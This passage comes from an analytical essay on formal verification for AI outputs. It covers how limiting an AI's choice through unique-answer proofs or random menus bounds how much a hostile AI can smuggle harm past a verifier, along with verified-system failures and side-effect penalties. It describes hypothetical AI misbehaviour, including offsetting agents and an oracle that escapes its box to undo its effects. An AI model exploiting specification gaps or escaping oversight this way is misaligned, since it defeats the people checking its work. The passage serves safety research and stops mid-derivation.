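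The size of that "enormous amount" depends on a strong assumption in the basic theorem, that the values of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns one blackout is bad therefore learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, but the groups are still independent of each other. They also prove that some proxy, combined with a limited amount of optimization, does better than no optimization at all, but the proof doesn't show how to find that amount.

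Their result doesn't imply that a random passing output is safe. Random behaviour is harmless in their model because it achieves almost nothing, but every passing output does something difficult, such as heating a house or, in Christiano's example, curing cancer.

### Counting the choice left open

The number of passing outputs limits how much a chooser can influence the result. If N outputs pass, the choice among them amounts to log₂ N bits. For example, if a list of twenty patients is sorted by urgency and all are equally urgent, every ordering satisfies the sorting specification, so there are 20! possible results, or about 61 bits of choice. Requiring tied records to stay in their original order reduces this to zero. The choice among the million boilers amounts to about 20 bits, and it takes only about 13.3 bits to single out one design in 10,000.

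Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes to remove this freedom. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI's outputs against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. To stop a very intelligent AI from smuggling something dangerous into a verified solution, Ammann would require a proof that the solution is correct and also that it is the only one:

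φ(y) ∧ ∀z (φ(z) → z = y).

If the answer is proven to be unique, the AI has at most one bit of influence, because it can only give that answer or decline. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the entropy of the AI's choice (roughly, how many bits of freedom it has).

Some questions have only one passing answer, even without added constraints. For example, every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, so people who ask for the factors of a large number know in advance that only one answer can pass. That answer can be very hard to find but easy to check, and the AI cannot influence what it is.

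The remaining bit still gives a hostile AI some power. If 10,000 questions have unique answers and only one of the answers is harmful, the AI could answer that question and decline the other 9,999. People would receive no more harmful answers than an honest oracle would have given them, but they would lose all the benefits.

Most useful requests have no unique answer. There are many ways to design a bridge, treat a disease or write a program, so no one can prove that there is only one. People can force a single answer by adding a rule for breaking ties. The scheme in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* was meant to produce the shortest proof, and the first in dictionary order among those of equal length. To verify such an answer directly, people would need to prove that every earlier candidate fails, and that proof could be impractically long. Christiano tried to avoid this by rewarding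 and punishing a series of AIs, but he withdrew that part of the scheme.

The rule for breaking ties can also bring the danger back. "The cheapest boiler that meets φ" has one answer if no two designs tie for the lowest price. A checker could accept a proof that the answer is correct and unique, and the boiler would still have no valve. "The shortest program" carries a similar risk, because safeguards make a program longer. A rule unrelated to cost or size would be better. Christiano mentions adding random constraints until exactly one solution remains, which should be closer to a random pick.

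### Limiting the AI to a small menu

Where nobody can make the answer unique, people could offer the AI a limited menu. A machine outside the AI's control draws 2ᵏ passing outputs at random, and the AI chooses one of them, so it has at most k bits of choice. If a fraction h of all passing outputs is harmful, the chance that the menu contains at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − h)^(2ᵏ) ≤ 2ᵏ × h.

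The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Even a hostile AI can't do harm more often than this, since it can't choose a harmful output that isn't on the menu. With h = 1/10,000, the figures are:

| k | Outputs on the menu | Upper limit, 2ᵏ × h | Chance of a harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
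| 3 | 8 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 128 | 1.28% | 1.27% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 14 | 16,384 | over 100% | 81% |

With three bits of choice, a hostile AI gets an opportunity to do harm about one time in 1,250. With fourteen bits, the upper limit on that probability is useless, and the true probability is about four in five. The risk from three bits may be acceptable in return for some choice, but fourteen bits give a hostile AI nearly as much power as a free choice among all million boilers.

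The menu restrains the indifferent chooser in the same way, but it lowers quality, because the cheapest of eight random boilers will usually cost more than the cheapest of a million. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers", which she offered as a safer alternative to systems that maximize. A quantilizer also gives up some quality for safety, by picking at random from the best-scoring portion of the options instead of taking the very best. If it picked from the cheapest eighth of the boilers, it would have 125,000 designs to choose from. Even if all 100 dangerous ones were in that group, the risk would be 100/125,000, or 0.08%, the same as the upper limit for a menu of eight.

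*Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. For the boilers, people would need to know h. They could inspect passing designs drawn at random, but they would need about 30,000 inspections without finding a dangerous design to be 95% confident that h is below 1/10,000. They would also have to recognize the danger when they saw it. This is easier than thinking of it in advance, and seeing one boiler without a valve might prompt somebody to add the missing clause.

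The calculation depends on the menu being random, so a limit on entropy alone isn't enough. An AI that always proposes the same boiler without a valve makes a choice with zero entropy, but the boiler is still dangerous. Random menus are also hard to produce. People usually ask a powerful AI for a new drug because they can't find even one molecule that meets the specification, let alone eight drawn at random from all those that do. If the AI supplies the menu, it can make every molecule on it harmful.

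Even a perfectly random menu can't bring the risk below h. At k = 0 the AI has no choice, but one boiler in 10,000 is still dangerous. Similarly, if only one molecule meets a drug specification and it is poisonous, the drug will kill the patient even if the proof of uniqueness is valid.

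## Why verified systems have still failed

A specification gap is more dangerous when the chooser is hostile or indifferent, but verified systems have also failed when everyone involved wanted them to work. Engineers have built verified compilers, operating systems and encryption libraries, and others have searched them for faults. Locating each fault is easier if we separate what the program does from what its users want to happen in the world.

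### From the program to the world

Software engineering researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out this separation in the 1990s. Zave recounts that they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood what a requirement was. They published the mature version of their scheme in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page based on that paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world that matters to a project, and the machine as the computer system the engineers will build.

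The requirement R describes what people want to be true in the environment. The specification S describes how the machine must behave where it meets the environment. The domain assumptions W describe how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. Lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), *A reference model for requirements engineering*, name the relation between the three after Zave and Jackson:

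S ∧ W ⊢ R.

A system meets its users' requirements if the program satisfies its specification, the assumptions about the world are true, and the requirements follow from the specification and assumptions together. A checker normally covers only the first condition. Engineers could also write the assumptions and requirements in a formal language and have a checker confirm the third, but no checker can find out whether the assumptions are true.

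*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes traffic lights that change when detectors under the road sense metal. Suppose R is that everybody who waits at a red light gets a green one within two minutes, S is that the light turns green within two minutes of a signal from the detector, and W is that the detector sends a signal whenever somebody is waiting. Bicycles often contain too little metal to trigger the detector, so W is false for cyclists, and they can wait at a red light for more than two minutes while the controller does exactly what S requires.

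If S required only that crossing streets never have a green light together, it would be too weak. A controller that kept every light red forever would satisfy S, and no fact about detectors would make that controller meet R. R can also be incomplete. Smith once saw a tractor only halfway across when the other street's light turned green. Everybody may have had a green light within two minutes, but R contained nothing about clearing the junction. The diagnosis depends on how R is written. If R had also required each vehicle to cross safely, the cause would have been a false assumption about vehicle speed.

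A false domain assumption contributed to an accident that killed two people on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain and ran off the end of the runway. An A320 slows down partly by raising panels on its wings, called ground spoilers, and by reversing engine thrust. Either can be deadly in flight, so the aircraft's systems blocked both until sensors indicated a landing. The spoilers needed weight on both main landing-gear legs or wheels turning at more than 72 knots, and the reversers needed weight on both legs.

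The designers assumed that an aircraft on the runway would produce those readings. The pilots had banked slightly for an expected crosswind, so the right leg touched down about nine seconds before the left. The runway was wet, and the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning up. For those nine seconds the software kept the spoilers and reversers blocked, as its specification required, even though the aircraft was on the ground. This case involves no formal proof, but proving that the software met its specification would not have helped, because it already did.

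### Smith, Fetzer and the replies

Smith's paper, written for a 1985 symposium on accidental nuclear war, begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The people assessing the threat doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the rising moon.

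Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have revealed the problem. The designers would have written the program and its specification using the same simplified model of the world, which left out the moon's reflection. Every model has to leave things out, or nobody could reason with it. But a computer that launches a missile or injects a drug acts on the whole world, including the parts its designers ignored. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but according to Smith nobody has a theory of how a model relates to the world. He therefore wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call their results proofs of "relative consistency" between a program and a specification.

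He also shows that a specification can fail to capture what its author intended even in pure arithmetic. A program that must split a number C into A and B, with A × B = C, can return 1 and 14 when given 14. If the programmer then forbids 1, it can return −1 and −14. Physical products are harder to specify. A contract for a refrigerator might fix its temperature, power use, price and volume, yet a cold plastic bag could satisfy it, and so could a refrigerator that flings things at whoever opens the door. The contract can also be too strict. A customer who runs a toaster inside a working refrigerator could complain that it no longer stays between 3 and 6 degrees. To answer, the manufacturer has to define proper use, which is a domain assumption.

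Part of Smith's argument is out of date. He reported that verified programs had at most a few hundred lines, whereas the American missile-defence project known as Star Wars would need at least ten million. Programmers have since verified programs hundreds of times longer than those he knew. But a longer proof based on the same model would still have omitted the moon, because the model did not include it.

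James Fetzer's *Program Verification* (1988) argued that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance. People can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures. But a program running on a machine is a physical process, so predictions of its behavior rest on observation and are always uncertain.

Fetzer's article drew many angry letters. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, separates the substantial replies from the abuse. In one, Bevier, Young and another Smith argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that if nobody could use a mathematical model of a real gate, physical science would be impossible too. They described verification as a way to make highly accurate predictions about running programs,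 which does not require the certainty Fetzer was attacking. Dobson and Randell, whom the journal invited to put the dispute in perspective, faulted both sides. They thought that advocates of verification had oversold it, and that Fetzer had misunderstood how a proof justifies trust in a program. In their view, a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) refutes in a few lines the claim that verifying a real program is impossible. If a specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. But such a specification excludes nothing, so every unsafe output passes and the specification gap is as large as it can be. A guarantee is useful only when it excludes something, and then it usually depends on assumptions about the machine.

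The logician Barwise accepted that a proof is about a mathematical model, but thought this was no bigger a problem for verification than for the rest of applied mathematics. He considered models of computers better than most, because people built the machines and understand them. He was much less confident about what he called computer system correctness, which also depends on a model of the users and their surroundings. He thought a user's beliefs, desires and skill with a mouse were far harder to model than a computer or the solar system. He also observed that many "bugs" in released programs come from situations nobody had anticipated.

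The dispute was sharper than it needed to be because a quotation was missing a phrase. Barwise had quoted Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, as saying that people could in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Hoare's sentence included the words "in any given environment", which make the claim depend on assumptions about the environment. Barwise replied that "environment" could still mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and that Fetzer's objection applied only if it meant the physical surroundings.

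Fetzer was right that no deduction establishes facts about hardware. Verification is still useful, but it relies on assumptions that people have to support in some other way. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) notes that programmers mostly don't plan for hardware or compiler failures, and that people who verify a security design typically assume that nobody can break the encryption it uses. He holds that somebody must address every such assumption, though not necessarily with a proof.

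### Proofs about attackers

A proof about an encryption system can remain valid even when the system fails. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme with a proof of security. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender divides m² by n and transmits the remainder. The key's owner knows the primes and can use them to recover a square root. Rabin proved that anyone else who could do this efficiently could also factor n efficiently. MIRI points out that nobody has proved factoring is hard, so the scheme's security rests on at least one domain assumption.

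Soon afterwards, Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, found a further assumption that an attacker could make false. If the attacker can trick the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, the scheme becomes much easier to break. This follows from Rabin's own proof, which turns any method of decryption into a method of factoring. The attacker picks a number x, sends the remainder of x², and asks for the decryption. That remainder usually has four square roots, and the owner cannot tell which one the attacker started from.

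If n = 77 and x = 10, the attacker sends 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. The square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the owner answers 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. An answer of 32 reveals the other prime, 11, in the same way. The answers 10 and 67 reveal nothing, but the attacker can try again with another x. The same steps work on a real key with hundreds of digits and still take very little computing.

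Rabin's theorem is still true. It protects messages only if attackers never obtain decryptions, so the failure is in W. Cryptographers can move the problem into S by requiring a proof that covers attackers who do obtain them, but they still have to decide what else an attacker might be able to do. MIRI's other examples include a 1998 attack by Daniel Bleichenbacher, who broke an early version of RSA by studying the error messages it returned, and attacks that measure a computer's power consumption while it works.

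WPA2, the protocol that secures most Wi-Fi networks, was verified against a specification that was too weak. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, the phone and the access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key-reinstallation attack. The attacker blocks the phone's final message, so the access point resends its previous one. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter that it uses to encrypt each packet differently. With repeated counter values, the attacker can begin to decrypt the traffic.

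The attacker never learns the key or impersonates either side during the handshake, so both proved properties hold throughout the attack. But the formal model had no clause about when a device may install a key, and the two properties were not enough to keep traffic private, as people wanted. The missing clause was short, and software makers could fix their products by ensuring that a repeated message didn't reset the counter.

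### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Individual cases show that a kind of failure is possible, but a systematic search gives a better idea of where failures are concentrated. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even when messages are lost or a machine crashes. The rules for doing this are notoriously hard to program correctly. Each prototype had a machine-checked proof that its core followed such rules.

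The researchers read the code and specifications, ran the systems under simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified rules and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects a verified core to the network and the disk. The proof about the core assumes that the shim layer behaves in a certain way, so these bugs made domain assumptions false, in this case assumptions about other software. Verdi, for example, regularly saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar relied on an algorithm designed for a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can drop or duplicate them. Nine of the eleven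 bugs could make servers crash or hang. IronFleet, the system with the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer.

One of the eleven came from verified code whose proof did not cover memory use. Verdi's developers had generated a function from their verified source that called itself once for each item in a list. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, the function used up the memory set aside for such calls and crashed the server.

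Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. This requirement matters because a network can deliver a request twice, and a bank, for example, should not process the same withdrawal twice. To demonstrate the omission, the researchers changed seven lines of code to remove the protection against duplicates, and the program still passed verification. They also proved from the specification that a counter could reach any value after a single operation.

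IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug. They knew about the omission and thought the application using their system could remove duplicates itself. S was strong enough for the developers' requirement but too weak for the one Fonseca and colleagues believed most users had. Nobody can settle that disagreement by inspecting S alone. In response, the developers added a source code comment explaining what the specification left out.

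The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar, in which one user uploads a photo and then a post about it. A check should have confirmed that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo. Instead, it tested for the post again, at a point the program could reach only if the post was there. The check could never fail, which made it a real, though accidental, instance of Ladkin's specification equivalent to TRUE.

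The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. In the worst case, the program that managed IronFleet's proofs stopped reading the prover's output too early and missed the line recording that the prover had crashed. It then reported success for any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. Because this was a fault in checking, like the kernel bugs in Lean, a program could have been wrong even if S, W and R were all right.

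Fonseca and colleagues attribute the verified cores' clean record to redundancy. A verified part can violate its intended property only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or tools contain a matching one, so that the proof still succeeds, whereas one mistake is enough in unverified code. They read a year of bug reports for four mature unverified systems and counted 12 bugs in the corresponding rules, with at least one in every system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users.

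### Correct code with a wrong specification

In February 2026 a public dispute broke out over Libcrux, a partly verified encryption library from the company Cryspen. After the security firm Symbolic Software published several faults in the library, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, wrote a defence, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), in which he said that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code.

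Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) answered with three. All were in the formal material for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on secret keys that cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers from 0 to 3328 into d bits and later expands them again. To expand a compressed number y, a program computes 3329 × y ÷ 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. It can do this by adding half the divisor first and then discarding the remainder:

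⌊(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) ÷ 2ᵈ⌋.

Cryspen's specification for decompression had 1664 in place of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The number 1664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3329, and Symbolic Software infers that the author used it for both formulas. With d = 4, zero should expand to 0, but the specification gave 104. Symbolic Software slightly exaggerates when it claims that the correct and incorrect formulas disagree on every input, since both expand 0 to 0 when d = 11.

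Elsewhere, the specification combined numbers in two incompatible representations, like adding a list of a sound's frequencies to its waveform. Both errors were in the specification, and the program that users ran was correct. Smith had warned in 1985 that a mismatch between a program and its specification gives no reason to trust the specification more than the program.

Completing the proofs would have exposed both mistakes, because nobody can prove that a program meets a specification it contradicts. But the build settings made the tools accept the connecting proofs without checking them. The tools accepted the third bug, a false statement that all numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit, for the same reason. Cryspen's documentation still listed the relevant module as fully verified. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen reruns its proofs before accepting any change to the code, but Symbolic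 Software searched the project and found no script that switched on full checking for the slower modules. Both are parties to the dispute. Symbolic Software sells security services and complains that Cryspen blocked its account and then adopted its fixes.

ML-KEM's users wanted the program to match the published standard, and in these places it did. The library had more serious trouble in code that nobody had verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), also from Symbolic Software, lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Four were in specifications and proofs. In the companion library, a 32-bit message counter could pass its limit of about 4.3 billion and restart from zero, so the library would reuse values that must never repeat. The Wi-Fi attack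 exploits the same kind of reuse, but the proof in that case lacked a clause, and nobody had written a proof about this counter.

In a further paper, *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) reports three classes of difference in meaning between libcrux's source code and the translation that a tool produces in the language of the proofs. A proof about the translation protects the user only if the source behaves the same way, so an inaccurate translation makes one of the domain assumptions false.

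The memory overflow that the lean-zip test found in Lean's runtime made another domain assumption false. According to kirancodes.me, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory for an array of n bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine could store in that form, the sum wrapped round to 23. The program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space. A Lean release note (2026) records a fix dated 14 April 2026, which also makes similar overflows crash the program instead of corrupting memory.

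### What verification prevented

The same records contain strong evidence that verification works for the properties it covers. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and its developers have proved that most of the translation preserves the program's meaning. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues that tested eleven compilers and found more than 325 bugs, eleven of them in CompCert. According to kirancodes.me, the study found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes, the stages that rearrange a program to make it faster. Because optimisation is difficult to get right, the absence of bugs in those passes is stronger evidence for verification than CompCert's low total.

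Bhargavan gives a similar account of HACL*, an encryption library that he helped develop and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers verified 245,000 lines of source code. In nine years of use, they twice had to correct a specification and then change the code and proofs to match. Users more often found bugs in the unverified supporting code, which is about 1,800 lines long, for example in how it ordered bytes on unusual machines. Bhargavan's account of his own project agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found in systems they had not built.

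Proving even a modest specification can rule out many failures. In *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, Chlipala considers a program that looks for the shortest route through a network. A programmer might prove that it returns the shortest route, that it returns some route, or only that every point in its answer belongs to the network. If an attacker could exploit a buffer overflow, a common error that lets outsiders overwrite memory and take control, all three statements would be false. A proof of any of them therefore rules out that attack, even though none mentions buffers.

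Chlipala also offers a solution to false assumptions between components. Suppose one team proves a program correct for a certain description of the processor, and another proves that the processor fits that description. If they join their proofs, the final theorem is only about which bytes come out when certain bytes go in. People no longer need to trust the description, because a serious error in it would make one of the proofs fail. Many of the bugs in Fonseca's study were at such boundaries between components, and an end-to-end proof could have caught those that made the final theorem false.

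A proof still depends on its outermost assumptions. Chlipala's example is Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors that extract secrets by measuring how long operations take. A theorem about bytes alone does not cover these attacks, because the bytes can be correct while their timing reveals a secret. He proposes including time in the theorems, which would help, but someone would have to recognize the next physical effect before the theorems could include it. Some harms also do not resemble a buffer overflow, as the file-deleting sorter shows.

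The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish a list of the outermost assumptions behind their proofs. These include that the hardware behaves as described, that the code which starts the machine is correct, and that any device able to write directly to memory is either trustworthy or under control. Engineers can then test each assumption, though listing it doesn't make it true. If pilots had seen the assumption that an aircraft on the runway always has weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels, one of them might have thought of a wet runway in a crosswind as an exception.

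### Why there is no failure rate

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate for verified systems in general. That would require a representative sample, a record of how long each system ran and a consistent way of counting failures. Fonseca and colleagues chose three prototypes, caution against generalizing from so few, and say they can't know how many bugs they missed. They concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have undercounted faults elsewhere. Kobeissi studied a library whose maker was in dispute with his firm. People hear about Rabin's scheme and the Wi-Fi handshake because they failed, but rarely about verified programs that run for twenty years without trouble.

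It is also unclear how verification compares with other uses of the same effort. In a mailing-list reply to the Fonseca study, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that comparing verified systems with ordinary ones doesn't answer the practical question of which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. The Fonseca study, which examined three prototypes, was not designed to measure that.

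Researchers who count bugs are especially likely to miss incomplete requirements. They find bugs by comparing a system with some statement of what it should do, such as a published standard or its users' usual expectations. If that statement omits something people will later care about, a system that lacks it still matches the statement, and the researchers have nothing to report. The dispute over IronFleet's duplicate requests arose only because Fonseca and colleagues expected more from such a system than its developers did.

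Nearly all of the faults were accidents, so they give little idea of how often an adversary who chose the code would succeed. Fonseca and colleagues did run a small automated search to test specifications, making random changes to parts of IronFleet's code that they had selected and looking for versions that still passed verification but no longer removed duplicate requests. In one function the search took 18 attempts on average, and in the hardest of the three it took 8,015.

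## Whether "does no other harm" can be stated as a property

The obvious way to repair a specification that left out the relief valve or the user's files is to add a clause requiring the output to do no other harm. The specification gap would be empty if somebody could write that clause precisely and it excluded every harm that matters in circumstances c. Researchers in several fields have tried to write such a clause. The narrow versions work well in practice but don't cover most kinds of harm, while the broad ones require knowledge that people rarely have.

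### Listing what a program may change

A programmer who wants a sorting routine to leave everything else alone can't list everything else. Other parts of the program may hold arrays that the routine's author has never heard of. A frame condition avoids the problem by listing what the routine may change, so that everything else has to stay as it was. In Dafny, the clause begins with the word "modifies":

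```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

The "ensures" lines are the familiar clauses about order and equal counts. The "modifies" line lets the routine write to array a, but not to any other array or object that already exists. According to the Dafny manual, a method without this clause may not modify anything, so a programmer who forgets it gets an error message instead of a dangerous program. A sorter that also overwrote a second array would fail the check, even if nobody had thought about a second array.

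This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that people can't think of every patch in time, because one short line excludes countless effects that nobody imagined. But framing applies only to the heap, the memory a program reaches through references to arrays and objects. Files and network connections aren't on the heap. Printing is a separate kind of effect, and *Attributes*, another chapter of the Dafny manual, explains that the tool checks for it only if the user turns on an extra option. Under the default settings, a verified program that sorts hospital records could print every patient's name on a screen in the waiting room.

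A method may also write freely to any object it creates. So even a method that isn't allowed to modify any existing object can create enormous arrays until the machine runs out of memory, which is how the archive reader in lean-zip crashed.

Specification languages also differ on what counts as a change. Dafny forbids a method to write outside its frame even if it restores the old value afterwards. ACSL, a specification language for C, allows a temporary change if the function restores the old value before it returns. ACSL's rule is convenient, but another program might read the temporary value and act on it.

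Programmers can bring outside things into the frame by describing them. They add a variable that exists only for the proof, use it to represent something such as the contents of the disk, and state how each external operation changes it. Dafny assumes these statements are true because the operations' real code is in another language. *Modeling External State Correctly*, a page from the Dafny project's wiki, shows how a small mistake in such statements can invalidate the proofs. Its example is a table of text entries whose real code is in C#. The description of the operation "Put" specifies that the new entry will be in the table afterwards, but it has no "modifies" clause, so Dafny also assumes that the table stays the same. After one "Put", a table that started empty must be both empty and not empty. Dafny can prove anything from that contradiction, including that the file-deleting sorter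 never touches the disk.

### Comparing two runs

A program can also do harm without changing anything it shouldn't. A hospital's scheduling program could arrange its public timetable so that outsiders can work out a patient's diagnosis. The program still satisfies its frame condition, because it writes only to the timetable.

Computer security has a stricter condition for such cases, called non-interference. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe it as a policy under which the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Consider a simple program that reads a public input ℓ and a secret h, and prints out(ℓ, h). It satisfies non-interference if

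∀ℓ, h₁, h₂: out(ℓ, h₁) = out(ℓ, h₂).

The formula compares two runs with the same public input and different secrets. No condition on single runs can replace this comparison. Suppose the secret is one bit and the program prints one bit. A program that always prints 0 leaks nothing, and neither does one that always prints 1. A program that prints the secret leaks all of it. But when the secret is 0, the leaking program prints 0, as the first program would, and when the secret is 1, it prints 1, as the second would. Any test that examines one run at a time and accepts both harmless programs must therefore accept the leaking program.

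Clarkson and Schneider distinguish trace properties, which are conditions on single runs, from hyperproperties, which are conditions on the whole set of a system's runs. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property because a single run is enough to expose a violation. All the information-flow policies they investigated were hyperproperties, and so is a limit on the average response time across all runs.

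A checker can still handle hyperproperties. When the output is a program, φ can be a condition on the set of all its runs. Clarkson and Schneider show that a standard proof technique extends to conditions whose violation always shows up in some fixed number of runs, such as two. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the specification languages and checking methods that researchers have developed since.

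If an AI fills in the details of a loose design, a hyperproperty proved for the design has to be proved again for the finished system. Programmers often start with a specification that permits many behaviours and narrow it step by step. Narrowing can't break a trace property, because it only removes runs, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that may print 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on the secret. A system that always prints the secret bit makes only choices that the original permitted, yet it leaks the bit completely.

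Non-interference is also too strict for most programs that have to give people information. A login screen accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones, so its output depends on a secret. To allow this, designers have to write an exception and consider how people might abuse it. One rejected PIN reveals very little, but a thief who can try all 10,000 four-digit PINs will find the right one. The designers therefore also have to remember to limit the number of attempts.

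People would have to give up even more to exclude every effect on the rest of the world. They could treat an oracle's answer as the secret and everyone outside the box as the low-clearance observer. Non-interference would then require the world to look the same whatever the oracle answered. An oracle whose answers nobody reads would meet that condition, but people ask questions because they intend to act differently depending on the answer.

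### Putting a price on change

If a useful system must change the world, designers could try to limit how much it changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked on this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They wanted an agent that carries a box across a room without breaking vases, even though nobody has told it about vases. At each step the agent receives

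r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the ordinary reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The function d measures how far the new state of the world is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict rule because a ban on irreversible changes would stop the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the harm of breaking eggs. A specification, however, is a strict rule. To turn d into something a checker could test, people would have to set a maximum that allows broken eggs but not broken vases.

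Their own measure of d, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to possible states of the world:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum is over every state x in S, the set of all states. In the simplest version, with no randomness, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x in any number of steps, and 0 if it can't.

A robot can stand at A or B in a room with one vase, which is either intact or broken, so the room has four possible states. The robot can reach all four while the vase is intact, since it can still break the vase, but only two once the vase is broken. Breaking the vase therefore gives d = 0.5, while walking from A to B gives d = 0. If β is 1 and a shortcut through the vase is worth 0.1 in saved time, the robot goes around the vase.

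With n vases there are 2 × 2ⁿ states, and a robot that has broken k vases can reach only 1/2ᵏ of them, so d = 1 − 1/2ᵏ. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it gives the maximum penalty of 1 for one broken vase or a hundred. Relative reachability gives a higher penalty for a hundred than for one, but in this room each broken vase adds half as much as the one before. The first adds 0.5 and the eleventh adds about 0.0005, so a robot that has already broken ten has little reason to spare the next.

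Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its penalty for action a in state s as

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to get after taking action a if it then pursued auxiliary goal i, and a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. If every vase has its own goal, which gives reward as long as that vase is whole, breaking the eleventh vase can be penalized as much as breaking the first. But then someone has to list the vases, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

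The choice of baseline also causes problems. If an agent is penalized for differences from the world's starting state, it is penalized for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer's eating it would have been irreversible. An alternative baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. In another simulation, an agent with that baseline earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke, then put it back so that it would break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so breaking it brought the world closer to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

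Yudkowsky described a much more drastic case in a 2012 forum discussion of low-impact oracles. Somebody asks an oracle whether a program ever halts, and it truthfully answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To restore the world to its baseline, the oracle breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

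Christiano replied that a sneeze does not noticeably change the probability of a hurricane. He suggested imagining that the hurricane happens if an odd number of a million small events occur. In that model, if the other events are independent and have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, changing one event changes the chance of a hurricane by

|(1 − 2p₁) × … × (1 − 2pₙ)|.

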